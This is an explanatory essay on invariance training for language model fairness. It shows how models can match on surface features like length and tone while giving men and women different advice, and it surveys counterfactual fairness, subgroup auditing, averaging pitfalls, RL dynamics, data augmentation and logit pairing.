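# Surface symmetry without substantive fairness in models trained for invariance

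## What invariance training asks for and what fairness requires

Invariance training methods teach a language model to respond alike to inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. For example, developers might give the model the same request from a woman and from a man, and penalise it for behaving differently. They use these methods to reduce demographic bias, to make political answers even-handed, and to stop models from shifting towards a user's stated opinion. How much fairer this makes a model is an open question. The penalty can act only on differences that developers can measure, and the length of an answer is much easier to measure than the quality of its advice.

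Suppose a man and a woman each tell a chatbot that they have spent four years as a marketing manager and that their last two reviews were excellent, then ask what to do next. Their messages are identical apart from the words "man" and "woman". Both get three friendly, encouraging paragraphs, but the chatbot tells the man to ask for a promotion at his next review and suggests that the woman look into flexible hours.

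These two messages form a counterfactual pair, which is two inputs that are identical except for one attribute. Each input is called an arm of the pair. Length, warmth, sentiment, hedging and format are surface features, which can be measured without judging an answer's content. The advice about promotion is part of the answer's substance, meaning its facts, recommendations and decisions, the effort put into it, and its assumptions about the person's ability. Political topics usually call for a looser arrangement called a matched pair, which makes the same request about two comparable subjects, such as rival politicians.

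Some differences in substance are proper. A question about medical risk may have one right answer for a woman and another for a man. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the American military draft, which applies only to men, so a model that gives both sexes the same answer about it is wrong. A difference that the attribute justifies is a warranted difference, and invariance training should preserve it.

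The career example is invented, but audits have found a similar pattern. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran 86,000 queries about job negotiations, varying gender cues while holding qualifications and occupation constant. In the 6,000 open-ended answers, standard items such as retirement and health benefits came up about equally often for women and men, but 80% of the mentions of childcare support went to women and 89% of the mentions of client engagement went to men. In a second experiment, which signalled gender only through first names and pronouns, all four models set higher salary targets for men, by margins ranging from $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) to $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6). *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) also reports salary advice that was in some cases substantially lower for women, with more than 27% of the comparisons between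 personas statistically significant.

Neither result is evidence about invariance training itself. Born and colleagues say their audit cannot trace the gap to any stage of training. The audit does show that answers can agree on the standard items and look reasonable one at a time, yet still steer two equivalent people in different directions.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own preferences is statistical discrimination. On this view, the difference is unwarranted even if women do value flexibility more on average and the models are predicting what each user would want. They add that these preferences depend on circumstances, and cite earlier work in which the gender gap in demand for family-friendly terms shrank once people saw the long-run cost in pay. Their argument seems right for a user who has given only a job history.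 But if a user mentions a newborn, the model should adapt, for fathers as well as mothers.

### Counterfactual fairness

The formal idea behind these comparisons comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. In words, a decision is fair to a person if it would have come out the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. In symbols, let $A$ be the protected attribute, $X$ the other observed facts about the person, $U$ the background factors that nobody observes, and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. Write $e$ for what one knows about an actual person, namely that $X = x$ and $A = a$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every such $e$,

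$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid e) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid e)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute could take. Both sides describe the same actual person. The subscript $a'$ means: set the attribute to $a'$ and let everything that depends on it change too. Working this out requires a causal model, and it takes three steps. One infers the hidden factors from what one knows about the person, replaces the attribute, and then recomputes whatever lies downstream of it.

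Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers tend to buy them. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars, though they drive no worse than anyone else. In this model, changing a customer's race changes the likely colour of their car, and so their premium. Pricing on colour alone is therefore unfair to that group, even though the insurer never looks at race.

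Tests on text usually change much less than this. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers that score comments for toxicity. One rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. Their criterion swaps the identity word and requires the two scores to stay within a tolerance, $|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon$. They call it more limited than counterfactual fairness in general, and the insurer example shows why. If the test swaps only the word for the driver's race in a written application, the red car stays in the text, so the premium does not change and the unfair insurer passes. The same problem arises with a career question that mentions six years at home with children. If the model discourages anyone with such a gap, a man and a woman who both have it get identical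 answers, but most of the people discouraged may well be women.

The word swap still has the advantage that everybody can agree on what it does. Garg and colleagues note the objection that race is a social construct, so changing a person's race "and all its associated factors" may not be a sensible operation, whereas replacing a word plainly is. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes the related point that applying the full definition requires choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world, choices the definition does not supply.

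### The invariance objective and its three choices

Most training methods in this area fit one template. Write $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ for the distribution of answers that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to input $x$. The invariance objective is the expected distance between some function of the model's behaviour on one arm and the same function on the other:

$$L_{\text{inv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x') \sim D}\left[\, d\big(f(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)),\; f(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x'))\big) \right]$$

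Training minimises this loss alongside the ordinary objective, with a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much invariance counts. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, give a broader version, in which consistency can be measured by any function that jointly scores two inputs and their outputs. They also explain that the ordinary objective has to stay because consistency on its own has degenerate solutions, such as a model so cautious that it never says enough to contradict itself. For example, a chatbot that told every user to see a careers adviser would have an invariance loss of zero.

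The formula leaves three choices implicit, one of which is $D$, the set of pairs. If $D$ includes a pair that warrants different answers, training pushes the model towards a wrong answer on at least one of the two. Garg and colleagues call such cases asymmetric counterfactuals, and give the example of "That's so gay", a common insult, and "That's so straight", which is not one. If $D$ leaves out a group, or the indirect cues that reveal it, the loss does not directly constrain how the model treats that group.

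The function $f$ determines what the comparison covers. The opening pair has zero loss if $f$ is word count, but the maximum loss if $f$ records whether the answer recommends asking for a promotion. Real cases are less stark. The four models that Born and colleagues audited in their second experiment set higher salary targets for men and advised them to negotiate over a wider range. A method that equalised only the targets could have left the difference in range.

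The choice of distance measure $d$ also matters, because comparing averages can hide a difference in risk. Suppose that the woman's answers earn a quality score of 2 half of the time and 10 the other half, while the man's always earn 6. The averages are equal, but she risks a low score and he does not. Averaging over pairs can also mislead. Garg and colleagues' definition requires every pair to stay within the tolerance, but the gap they report is a mean, which can be small even when a few pairs are very bad.

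### Why free text is harder than classification

For a classifier, the choice of $f$ is nearly automatic because the output is already a number. A chatbot produces paragraphs, and requiring them to be identical is too strict, since one answer may properly say "she" where the other says "he", and two answers can give the same advice in different words. Answers with similar wording can also give different advice, as with "ask for the promotion now" and "ask for the promotion later", which differ by a single word.

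Chatbot answers also vary from one run to the next. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a request for five project ideas for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes chose one meaning and sometimes the other, in proportions that varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference between the names disappeared. A single pair of answers therefore proves little about whether a model treats two users differently, and a sound comparison needs many samples from each version of the prompt.

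Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, write down what one would ideally require. Let $H(Y)$ extract from an answer $Y$ its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Write $q_x(h)$ for the probability that $H(Y)$ comes out as $h$ when the model answers prompt $x$. The two arms should then satisfy, for every possible behaviour $h$,

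$$q_x(h) \approx q_{x'}(h).$$

$H$ ignores names, pronouns and rewording. Demir and colleagues rightly include tone in it, since a condescending answer can wrong someone even when its advice is sound. But they acknowledge that $H$ has no general form for open-ended text, and nobody can write a formula for "same substance". Every method therefore compares a proxy for substance, perhaps word overlap or a quality score, and a model can give answers that match on that proxy while still treating the two people unfairly.

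*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that fairness in the rigorous sense developed for narrow tasks is intractable for general-purpose models, because different populations and uses impose different requirements. Even if that is right, a careful reader can often tell whether two particular answers offer equally good career advice.

Two stand-ins recur in the research. The first is the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it gives the preferred answer the higher score. That score replaces human approval during reinforcement learning. Because the training compares only answers to the same prompt, scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale, which makes it hard to compare two arms.

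The other is the judge, a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. Demir and colleagues give the judge one answer at a time and tell it to consider the same prompt with the attribute swapped. Eloundou and colleagues have a model compare answers to both versions side by side. The model's ratings in the second study agreed closely with human ratings on gender and less closely on race.

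Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train against such scores. It samples several answers to one prompt, standardises their scores within that group, and makes the above-average answers more likely. In its plain form, it does not compare one arm with the other.

Judges do not always find unequal treatment. Eloundou and colleagues found harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of answer pairs over random English prompts, and no significant gender difference in accuracy or clarity. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots routinely give women worse answers. It conflicts less with the negotiation audit than it might seem to, because Born and colleagues chose a topic where stereotypes could influence the answers and gave the models little other information.

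### Equal in form and equal in substance

The formal principle of equality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) takes from Aristotle, is to treat like cases as like. The principle is empty without a standard for which respects make two cases alike. The entry also describes legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between giving people equal treatment and treating them as equals, with equal concern and respect. Treating people as equals can require treating them differently.

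*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2021) applies the contrast between formal and substantive equality to algorithms. Formal equality means judging everyone by one standard, based on their characteristics at the moment of decision. Substantive equality also means considering the social hierarchies that shaped those characteristics. A college that admits students on grades and test scores alone satisfies formal equality, but it carries forward whatever racial inequality the schools produced. Green argues that mathematical definitions of fairness are narrow in the same way, so an algorithm can count as fair under them while making oppression worse.

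Many people think fairness requires only formal equality. The law professor Bruce Pardy, writing for ARL, a Canadian legal site, holds that the law should apply the same rules to everyone and treat people as individuals, not as members of groups. On this view, adjusting the rules by group is itself discrimination and helps only the groups that a court has decided to favour. Chief Justice John Roberts took a similar position in the 2007 US Supreme Court case *Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1*, writing that the way to end racial discrimination is "to stop discriminating on the basis of race".

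There are also practical reasons for equal treatment, and they matter for a chatbot. Eloundou and colleagues observe that names are an unreliable guide to demographics, so a model that adapts to names will often adapt to the wrong thing. A rule of equal treatment is also easier to check, and it requires fewer contested moral judgements from the developer. Demir and colleagues, who had to decide for each pair whether demographics should affect the answer, concede that others could reasonably dispute the claims their labels encode.

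None of this justifies answers that match only in length and tone. Pardy imagines a law that conscripts everyone with an Adam's apple. The law never mentions sex, but a court committed to formal equality may still find that it applies different standards to men and women. The opening pair fails the same test, because the model wrote both people three warm paragraphs but applied different standards to the man and the woman. So even someone who rejects substantive equality has reason to want the advice itself to match. Supporters of formal and substantive equality disagree about a further case, in which the model gives both people the same advice on what to ask for, but the woman's employer is less likely to grant it.

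## How a model can pass the chosen checks and still be unfair

Every fairness check compares a limited set of things, so a model can show no differences on any of them and still differ on something else. Researchers first identified this problem in classifiers, where audits compared too few groups of people. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named the problem and analyzed it mathematically in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Much of their analysis also applies to chatbots, where the checks may leave out features of the answers.

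### Groups that an audit leaves out

Kearns and colleagues imagine a population that is half black and half white, and half male and half female, with race and sex independent of each other. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

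An audit that compares men with women, and black people with white people, finds an acceptance rate of 50% in all four groups. Suppose the classifier accepts a share $p$ of black men. It must then accept $1-p$ of black women for the rate among black people to be 50%, and $1-p$ of white men for the rate among men to be 50%. The share for white women is then $p$. Every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 passes the audit, not only the fair value of one half. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to language models.

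The remedy that Kearns and colleagues propose is to compare acceptance rates over a large family of subgroups, $\mathcal{G}$. Each subgroup $g$ is a rule that uses the protected attributes to determine who belongs. Let $\alpha(g)$ be the subgroup's share of the population, and let $\beta(g)$ be the absolute difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. The classifier is fair at level $\gamma$ if

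$$\alpha(g)\,\beta(g) \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{G}.$$

In the example, black men are a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 points from the average, so the product is 0.125. For men as a whole, the product is zero. A second version of the definition replaces the acceptance rate with the false positive rate, which is the share of people who should be rejected that the classifier accepts.

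Multiplying by group size gives less weight to rates estimated from only a few people, which are unreliable. But it also makes harm to small groups look minor. A group that is 1% of the population and falls 50 points below the average scores 0.005, the same as a group that is half the population and falls one point below. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses a related measure with the same problem, so it also reports the worst group's error with the group's size divided out.

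The family $\mathcal{G}$ cannot contain every possible subgroup, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues liken requiring fairness for that set to overfitting. They restrict $\mathcal{G}$ to families of fairly simple rules, such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes. $d$ such attributes have $2^d$ combinations, but a sample that grows only in proportion to $d$ is large enough to estimate the rates for all of them.

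Searching through the combinations is harder. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts labels better than chance even if no rule in the family predicts them perfectly. Here, the labels are the classifier's own decisions. In the example, someone who knows only an applicant's sex, or only their race, can guess the decision correctly half of the time. The rule "accepted if a black man, otherwise rejected" is right 75% of the time. In general, a rule helps to predict the decisions if and only if it picks out an unfairly treated group.

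Weak agnostic learning is intractable in the worst case, even for simple families, so this equivalence means that no efficient auditor can be guaranteed to find every violation. It also means that anyone can use ordinary learning methods as auditors, and these often succeed on real data despite such worst-case results. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) reports a similar difficulty for multicalibration, a related standard that requires risk scores to be accurate within every subgroup. Estimating how far a given predictor falls short of this standard can be computationally harder than learning one that meets it.

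To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game between two algorithms:

1. The Learner picks the classifier with the lowest total of prediction error and penalties for unfairness to the subgroups found so far.
2. The Auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest violation and adds a penalty for it.
3. The two repeat this for thousands of rounds, and the final classifier is a random mixture of all the Learner's choices.

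A classifier that gives everyone the same label satisfies every fairness constraint, so the constraints can always be met. Only the error term rules out this classifier, much as only the ordinary training objective rules out a chatbot that sends every user to a careers adviser.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method by predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. They treated 18 attributes as protected, most of them related to race. Labelling every community low-crime gives an error of 30%. The trained classifiers ranged from 12% error with a fairness violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation.

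A follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), tested on four datasets whether subgroup fairness requires subgroup training or follows from fairness on single attributes. On three of them, training for equality on single attributes left much more subgroup unfairness than subgroup training did. The exception was a dataset of law students, where training on single attributes was nearly enough to achieve subgroup fairness. On the communities dataset, subgroup training cut the fairness violation from 0.026 to under 0.005, while error rose from 12% to 16%. For a subgroup that makes up 10% of the population, that reduces the gap in false positive rates from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

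These results are for simple linear classifiers, measured on their training data. The Auditor was also a heuristic, so it could have missed larger violations. To check, the researchers exhaustively audited 400 subgroups defined by two attributes. Before fairness training, 61% of the subgroups had violations above 0.02, and after 1,301 rounds none had a violation above 0.0028.

Few companies use such methods. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, say this is partly because practitioners must specify subgroups by hand, which they often find difficult. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing methods for working from a fixed list of groups and accepting any violation below the tolerance. Its alternative checks every subgroup that appears in the data and abstains from predicting where it cannot be consistent.

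### Features that a comparison leaves out

A check can include every group and still miss unfairness if it measures the wrong thing. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) describes a case in which the most accurate classifier accepts everybody, so both groups have identical acceptance and error rates. But many other classifiers are almost as accurate, and across these, decisions about one group change more often than decisions about the other. That group's acceptance therefore depends more on which model the developer happened to choose, a difference that the usual rates don't measure.

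Chatbot answers have far more features than a yes or a no, but the invariance objective compares only what its function $f$ measures. Swapping one answer for another with the same value of $f$ does not change the loss, so the objective does not penalize differences that $f$ does not measure.

Suppose a small-business adviser asks a chatbot whether a client should apply for a bank loan. The two versions of the question differ only in the client's sex. About the man, the chatbot writes: "His steady sales are a real strength, and I think he should probably apply now rather than wait until next year." About the woman, it writes: "Her steady sales are a real strength, and I think she should probably wait until next year rather than apply now."

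Both replies have 21 words, including the same compliment and the same two hedges, "I think" and "probably". Apart from the pronouns, they use the same words in a different order. Any measure that counts words or adds up a sentiment score for each word gives both replies the same result. An invariance loss built from such measures is therefore zero, even though the man applies for a loan this year and the woman does not.

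### The gap as a class of tests

Developers can use several measures at once, and there is a general formula for the gap that a set of measures can detect. Let $P$ be the distribution of the model's answers on one arm and $Q$ the distribution on the other. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of test functions, each of which turns an answer into a number between 0 and 1. The gap is the largest difference in means that any test in the class produces:

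$$d_{\mathcal{F}}(P,Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Big|\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[f(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[f(y)] \,\Big|$$

Statisticians call this an integral probability metric, and *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) gives the general definition. Some familiar fairness criteria have this form. For example, one version of statistical parity compares the shares of two groups that score below each possible threshold. *Metrizing Fairness* (2022) shows that this is an integral probability metric with step functions as the tests.

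If the class of tests is small, the gap can be zero for two quite different distributions. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (2016) notes that the class must be large enough before the formula is a true distance, which is zero only when the distributions are identical. This is one reason for developers to use more tests.

Suppose a chatbot's answers about a man and a woman match in length, sentiment and hedging, but it recommends applying now in 80% of its answers about the man and 30% of its answers about the woman. Those features could also match in two harmless cases. In one, the advice is always the same and only the pronouns differ. In the other, the chatbot correctly says that the military draft applies to the man and not to the woman.

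| Tests in the class | Unequal loan advice | Only pronouns differ | Draft question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, sentiment, hedges | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus the recommended action | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Every function of the text | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding one test of substance catches the unfair loan advice, but it also flags the draft answers, which should differ. Allowing every test flags everything, because one of the tests is whether the answer contains "she". That test alone gives the maximum gap of 1, so the loan question would score 1 even if the advice were equal. Training a model to reduce this number would therefore not reward it for improving the advice.

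A sensible class of checks must cover the recommended action but ignore pronouns. Developers can neutralise pronouns before comparing answers, and they can leave out pairs whose answers should differ. Both steps require someone to decide in advance which differences matter.

An evaluator who measures similarity in meaning doesn't have to list the tests one by one, but still has to choose what counts as similar. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) fails a model when its two answers are not similar enough in meaning. It compares several metrics, mainly at a threshold of 0.9, and calls the choice of metric critical. The two loan replies are about the same subject and share nearly all of their words, so some metrics would probably rate them nearly identical.

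Developers can also search for a test automatically by training a classifier to predict which arm an answer came from. If it predicts better than chance, the answers differ between the arms, so auditing is linked to learning here just as it is for subgroups. But unless the developers first remove the pronouns from the answers, the classifier will detect the difference in pronouns.

Whether a model appears fair can depend on the kind of test used. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), GPT-4 and LLaMA gave career advice to every identity group, so they passed a test of access, but the tone and hedging of the advice varied with identity.

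### Averages that cancel out

A good measure of substance can still miss unfairness if developers average its scores in the wrong place. Suppose a reliable judge scores the quality of career advice out of 10, and developers compare the scores for advice given to men and to women on four questions.

| Job the user asks about | Man's score | Woman's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 9 | 5 | +4 |
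| Nursing | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| Banking | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Primary teaching | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The average gap is zero even though every pair is four points apart. Men get better advice about stereotypically male jobs and women get better advice about the others, so these gaps cancel out in the average. This is another case of gerrymandering, with occupation in place of race.

A measure that averages score differences before squaring them misses differences that cancel across pairs. If $r$ and $r'$ are the two scores in a pair, averaging first gives $(\mathbb{E}[r - r'])^2 = 0$ here, while squaring first gives $\mathbb{E}[(r - r')^2] = 16$. The mean absolute difference and the largest difference, both 4, also reveal the problem.

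In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, Zhao and Ng (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in their own measure, which compares each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people. If someone gets 0.5 and two people equally similar to them get 0.1 and 0.9, the measure is zero even though each of those predictions differs from theirs by 0.4. Zhao and Ng accept this because they want to identify individuals whom a model treats oddly, and because requiring similar predictions for every pair of similar people can be too strict.

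Cancelling on this scale does happen in language models. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether short texts contained bias, then added a second attribute to the person described and asked again. When they added "White" to texts about gender, Llama 3.3 70B's F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, rose only from 0.560 to 0.562, but 21% of its right answers became wrong and 22% of its wrong answers became right.

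This comparison is between texts with and without an added word, so it does not show that the model treats one race worse than another. Some of the changes may also have nothing to do with race, because any edit to a prompt can alter an answer. Zhang and colleagues tried a neutral word, "standing", on a different task, and it moved the average score less than "White" or "Black" did. That control also compares averages, so it does not show how many individual answers the neutral word flipped.

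Even when differences do not cancel out, an average can understate how unequally a few people are treated. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models justified decisions about different demographic groups, using eight measures such as length, hedging and sentiment. The mean disparity was well above the median on all eight, because a minority of pairs had very unequal explanations.

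Measuring gaps within pairs also stops random variation from cancelling out. If a perfectly fair model's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, two single answers will differ by about 2.3 points on average. Averaging 16 answers on each side of the pair reduces this to about 0.6 points, but not to zero. The natural remedy is to measure the gap between two batches of answers to the *same* prompt and count only the part of the pair's gap that exceeds it. *AgentFairBench* (2026) shows why such a baseline matters. Its statistic depends on how many groups it compares, and this dependence turned out to account for almost all of an earlier headline result.

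### Why training might or might not exploit the blind spot

So far, the argument proves only that a model *can* match on the surface and differ in substance, not that training will produce such a model. A chatbot that gives both clients the same good advice also has an invariance loss of zero, just as $p = 1/2$ passes the audit in the first example. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained multiple models that performed similarly on familiar data but behaved differently on unfamiliar data, so the training objective alone did not determine which model training would produce.

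One thing that could tip the outcome is the starting model. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving away from it, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $R$ the reward and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best possible policy is then

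$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds where they were.

A similar result holds for an invariance penalty. Call an answer's length, tone and hedging its surface profile, and suppose that both the penalty and the reward depend only on this profile. The KL divergence then splits into two parts, one for changes in how often each profile occurs and one for changes in the advice given within each profile. Changing how often profiles occur can improve the objective, but changing the advice within a profile only increases the divergence, so an ideal optimiser would leave that advice unchanged.

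Suppose the starting model recommends applying for the loan in 80% of answers about the man and 50% of answers about the woman, whatever the surface profile. Training can make the profiles identical, but the rates will stay at 80% and 50%, because raising the woman's rate to 80% would add about 0.19 to the KL divergence for answers about her and leave the invariance loss unchanged.

The result is different if the advice depends on the surface. Suppose long answers recommend applying 90% of the time and short ones 30%, for men and women alike, but 80% of the man's answers are long and only 40% of the woman's. The chatbot then recommends applying in 78% of his answers and 54% of hers. If training brings the share of long answers to 60% for both, the recommendation rate becomes 66% for both, so matching the length removes the whole difference in advice. Real models probably fall between these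 two cases, and surface matching helps more when the substance depends more on the surface.

In practice, the reward also depends on the substance of the advice. If it is much higher for good advice, and the same advice is good for both clients, it will push both arms towards that advice even without the invariance penalty. This is most likely for questions with clear right answers, and less likely for the loan question, where a reward model may score both "apply now" and "wait" highly.

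The reward can also push the other way. Demir and colleagues found that their reward model slightly preferred answers written for the prompt it was scoring over answers written for the counterpart, even when the answers mentioned no race or gender. They also found that a nearly invariant starting model became less invariant under ordinary reinforcement learning. In the formula above, even a small bonus of 0.2 with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the tailored answer by $e^2$, or about 7. If an invariance penalty then discourages only tailoring in length or tone, the model is still rewarded for other tailoring. This seems to me the most plausible route to surface fairness, since it works even if the starting model is fair.

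Evidence from real training fits the idea that reinforcement learning stays near its starting point. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. In one small experiment, a network had to label each image of a digit with any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so many different solutions were equally good. Reinforcement learning settled on solutions close to the original network, even without an explicit KL penalty, while fine-tuning could end up far away, depending on the labels.

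Shenfeld and colleagues did not study fairness, but their finding suggests that reinforcement learning on surface features would tend to preserve whatever advice the model already gave, fair or not. By contrast, fine-tuning on one full answer for both arms would make the advice more similar, along with the surface features, because that answer includes the advice.

Training may produce fairer advice than the formulas suggest, because they treat the answers to each prompt as separately adjustable, whereas a neural network uses the same parameters for all of them. To equalise length, tone and hedging across thousands of varied questions, a network could learn many small corrections, or it could learn to ignore the client's sex. Ignoring the client's sex would equalise the advice too, and may be easier to learn when the training questions are diverse. The closest evidence comes from the subgroup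 experiments, where training on single attributes also reduced subgroup unfairness on three of the four datasets, though by less than direct training did. Whether large language models generalise in this way still has to be tested.

### Where the comparison with subgroups fails

The audit misses unfairness to subgroups only if that unfairness balances out. In the first example, a classifier that favours black men over black women must also favour white women over white men to pass. When an audit checks features of an answer instead, the unfairness doesn't have to balance out. A chatbot could give women worse advice on every question and still pass a check on length, so in this respect the problem with features is worse.

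Features are also harder to search than subgroups. The Auditor finds unfair subgroups by combining columns in a table that already records each person's attributes and the decision about them. A chatbot's answer has no column for "recommended waiting", so somebody has to think of that feature, and then a person or a judge has to read the answers and record it. The possible features also have no natural limit, whereas a list of attributes fixes which combinations exist.

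However, differences in substance are hard to hide in ordinary language, because different advice usually requires different words. A fairly modest set of tests will often detect those differences. The two loan replies match so closely only because they were designed to. In the negotiation audit by Born and colleagues, anyone who thought to count how often the answers mentioned childcare support would find a difference.

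## Swapped training examples and paired losses

The first invariance methods for text mostly trained classifiers, which output only a decision. If a classifier makes the same decision on both versions of an example, the match can hardly be one of style alone, because there is no separate advice that could differ. The match can still be superficial because of the inputs. Someone has to choose which words to swap, and a model may learn to ignore those words without ignoring the attribute they signal. Most of this work dates from 2018 to 2021 and used models far smaller than today's. Its numerical results are out of date, but developers still use the methods.

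### Counterfactual data augmentation

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, proposed counterfactual data augmentation, which changes only the training data:

1. Write a dictionary of gendered pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress".
2. Copy every training example, and replace each gendered word in the copy with its partner.
3. Give the copy the same label as the original.
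4. Train on the originals and the copies together.

If $D$ is the original data, made up of texts $x$ with labels $y$, and $c$ is the swap, the model trains on

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}.$$

Suppose "doctor" occurs with "he" in nine sentences and with "she" in one. After augmentation, the word occurs with each pronoun ten times, so the pronoun no longer helps predict the profession.

Crudely swapping gendered words produces some bad sentences. "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his", so Lu and colleagues used grammatical tags to pick the right one. They also left gendered words unchanged when they referred to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" did not become "King Elizabeth".

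One of the two test tasks was coreference resolution, in which a model identifies which words refer to the same person. For "The doctor ran because he is late", the model scores how strongly "he" is linked to "the doctor", and the bias is the change in that score when "she" replaces "he". Augmentation cut the average bias across dozens of occupations from 3.00 to 1.03 in one model and from 2.95 to 0.93 in another. It changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

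In the second task, a language model predicted the next word after "He is a" or "She is a". The grammatical swap reduced the difference in occupation probabilities between the two prompts by 46%, and the crude swap by 85%. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by less than one point from 83.4.

The models' decisions became more equal, which is evidence against the idea that invariance training changes only the surface. But the test swapped the same kind of words as the training did, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that one would expect the crude swap to remove all the bias on such a measure. The experiment shows that the models learned to rely less on pronouns, which is narrower than learning to ignore gender.

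Later studies found larger side effects from swapping. Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, measured how often a model prefers a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one. Plain swapping lowered this score from 79.9% to 68.4% in BERT and from 77.5% to 69.6% in GPT-2, two older language models. They then had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, and discarded the 30% of rewrites with the highest uncertainty under the smaller model. This raised the scores to 78.7% and 75.3%. Both methods reduced BERT's preference for stereotyped sentences only slightly, from 60% to about 58%, where 50% would be unbiased.

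A small study, *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), also compared plain swaps with rewrites by a language model. Swapping cut the accuracy gap between genders from 7.2 points to 0.7. Rewriting cut it only to 1.9 but gave the best overall accuracy. Plain swapping is still in use. For example, the software package *FairLangProc* (2025) implements augmentation with a list of word pairs.

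### Penalising the difference itself

Augmentation rewards a model for getting each arm right, but adds no penalty for treating the two differently. Counterfactual logit pairing, which Garg and colleagues developed for their toxicity classifiers, adds that penalty:

$$\sum_{x} J(f(x), y) + \lambda \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,\big|g(x) - g(x')\big|$$

Here $J$ is the ordinary prediction loss, and $x'$ is a copy of the comment with a different identity word. The logit $g(x)$ is the model's raw score, equal to $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a predicted probability $p$. With $\lambda = 1$, a pair scored 98% and 2% toxic adds about 7.8 to the loss, the difference between its logits, while a pair scored 14% and 14% adds nothing.

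Garg and colleagues compared pairing with augmentation and with "blindness", which replaces every identity word with one placeholder. They trained on Wikipedia comments from a set of 160,000, used 35 identity words for the swaps, and held back 12 others. The gaps below are average differences in predicted toxicity on short, non-toxic comments from another forum.

| Method | Gap, trained words | Gap, held-out words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
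|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.140 | 0.091 | 98% | 2% |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 61% | 61% |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 82% | 11% |
| Pairing, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.002 | 0.076 | 14% | 14% |

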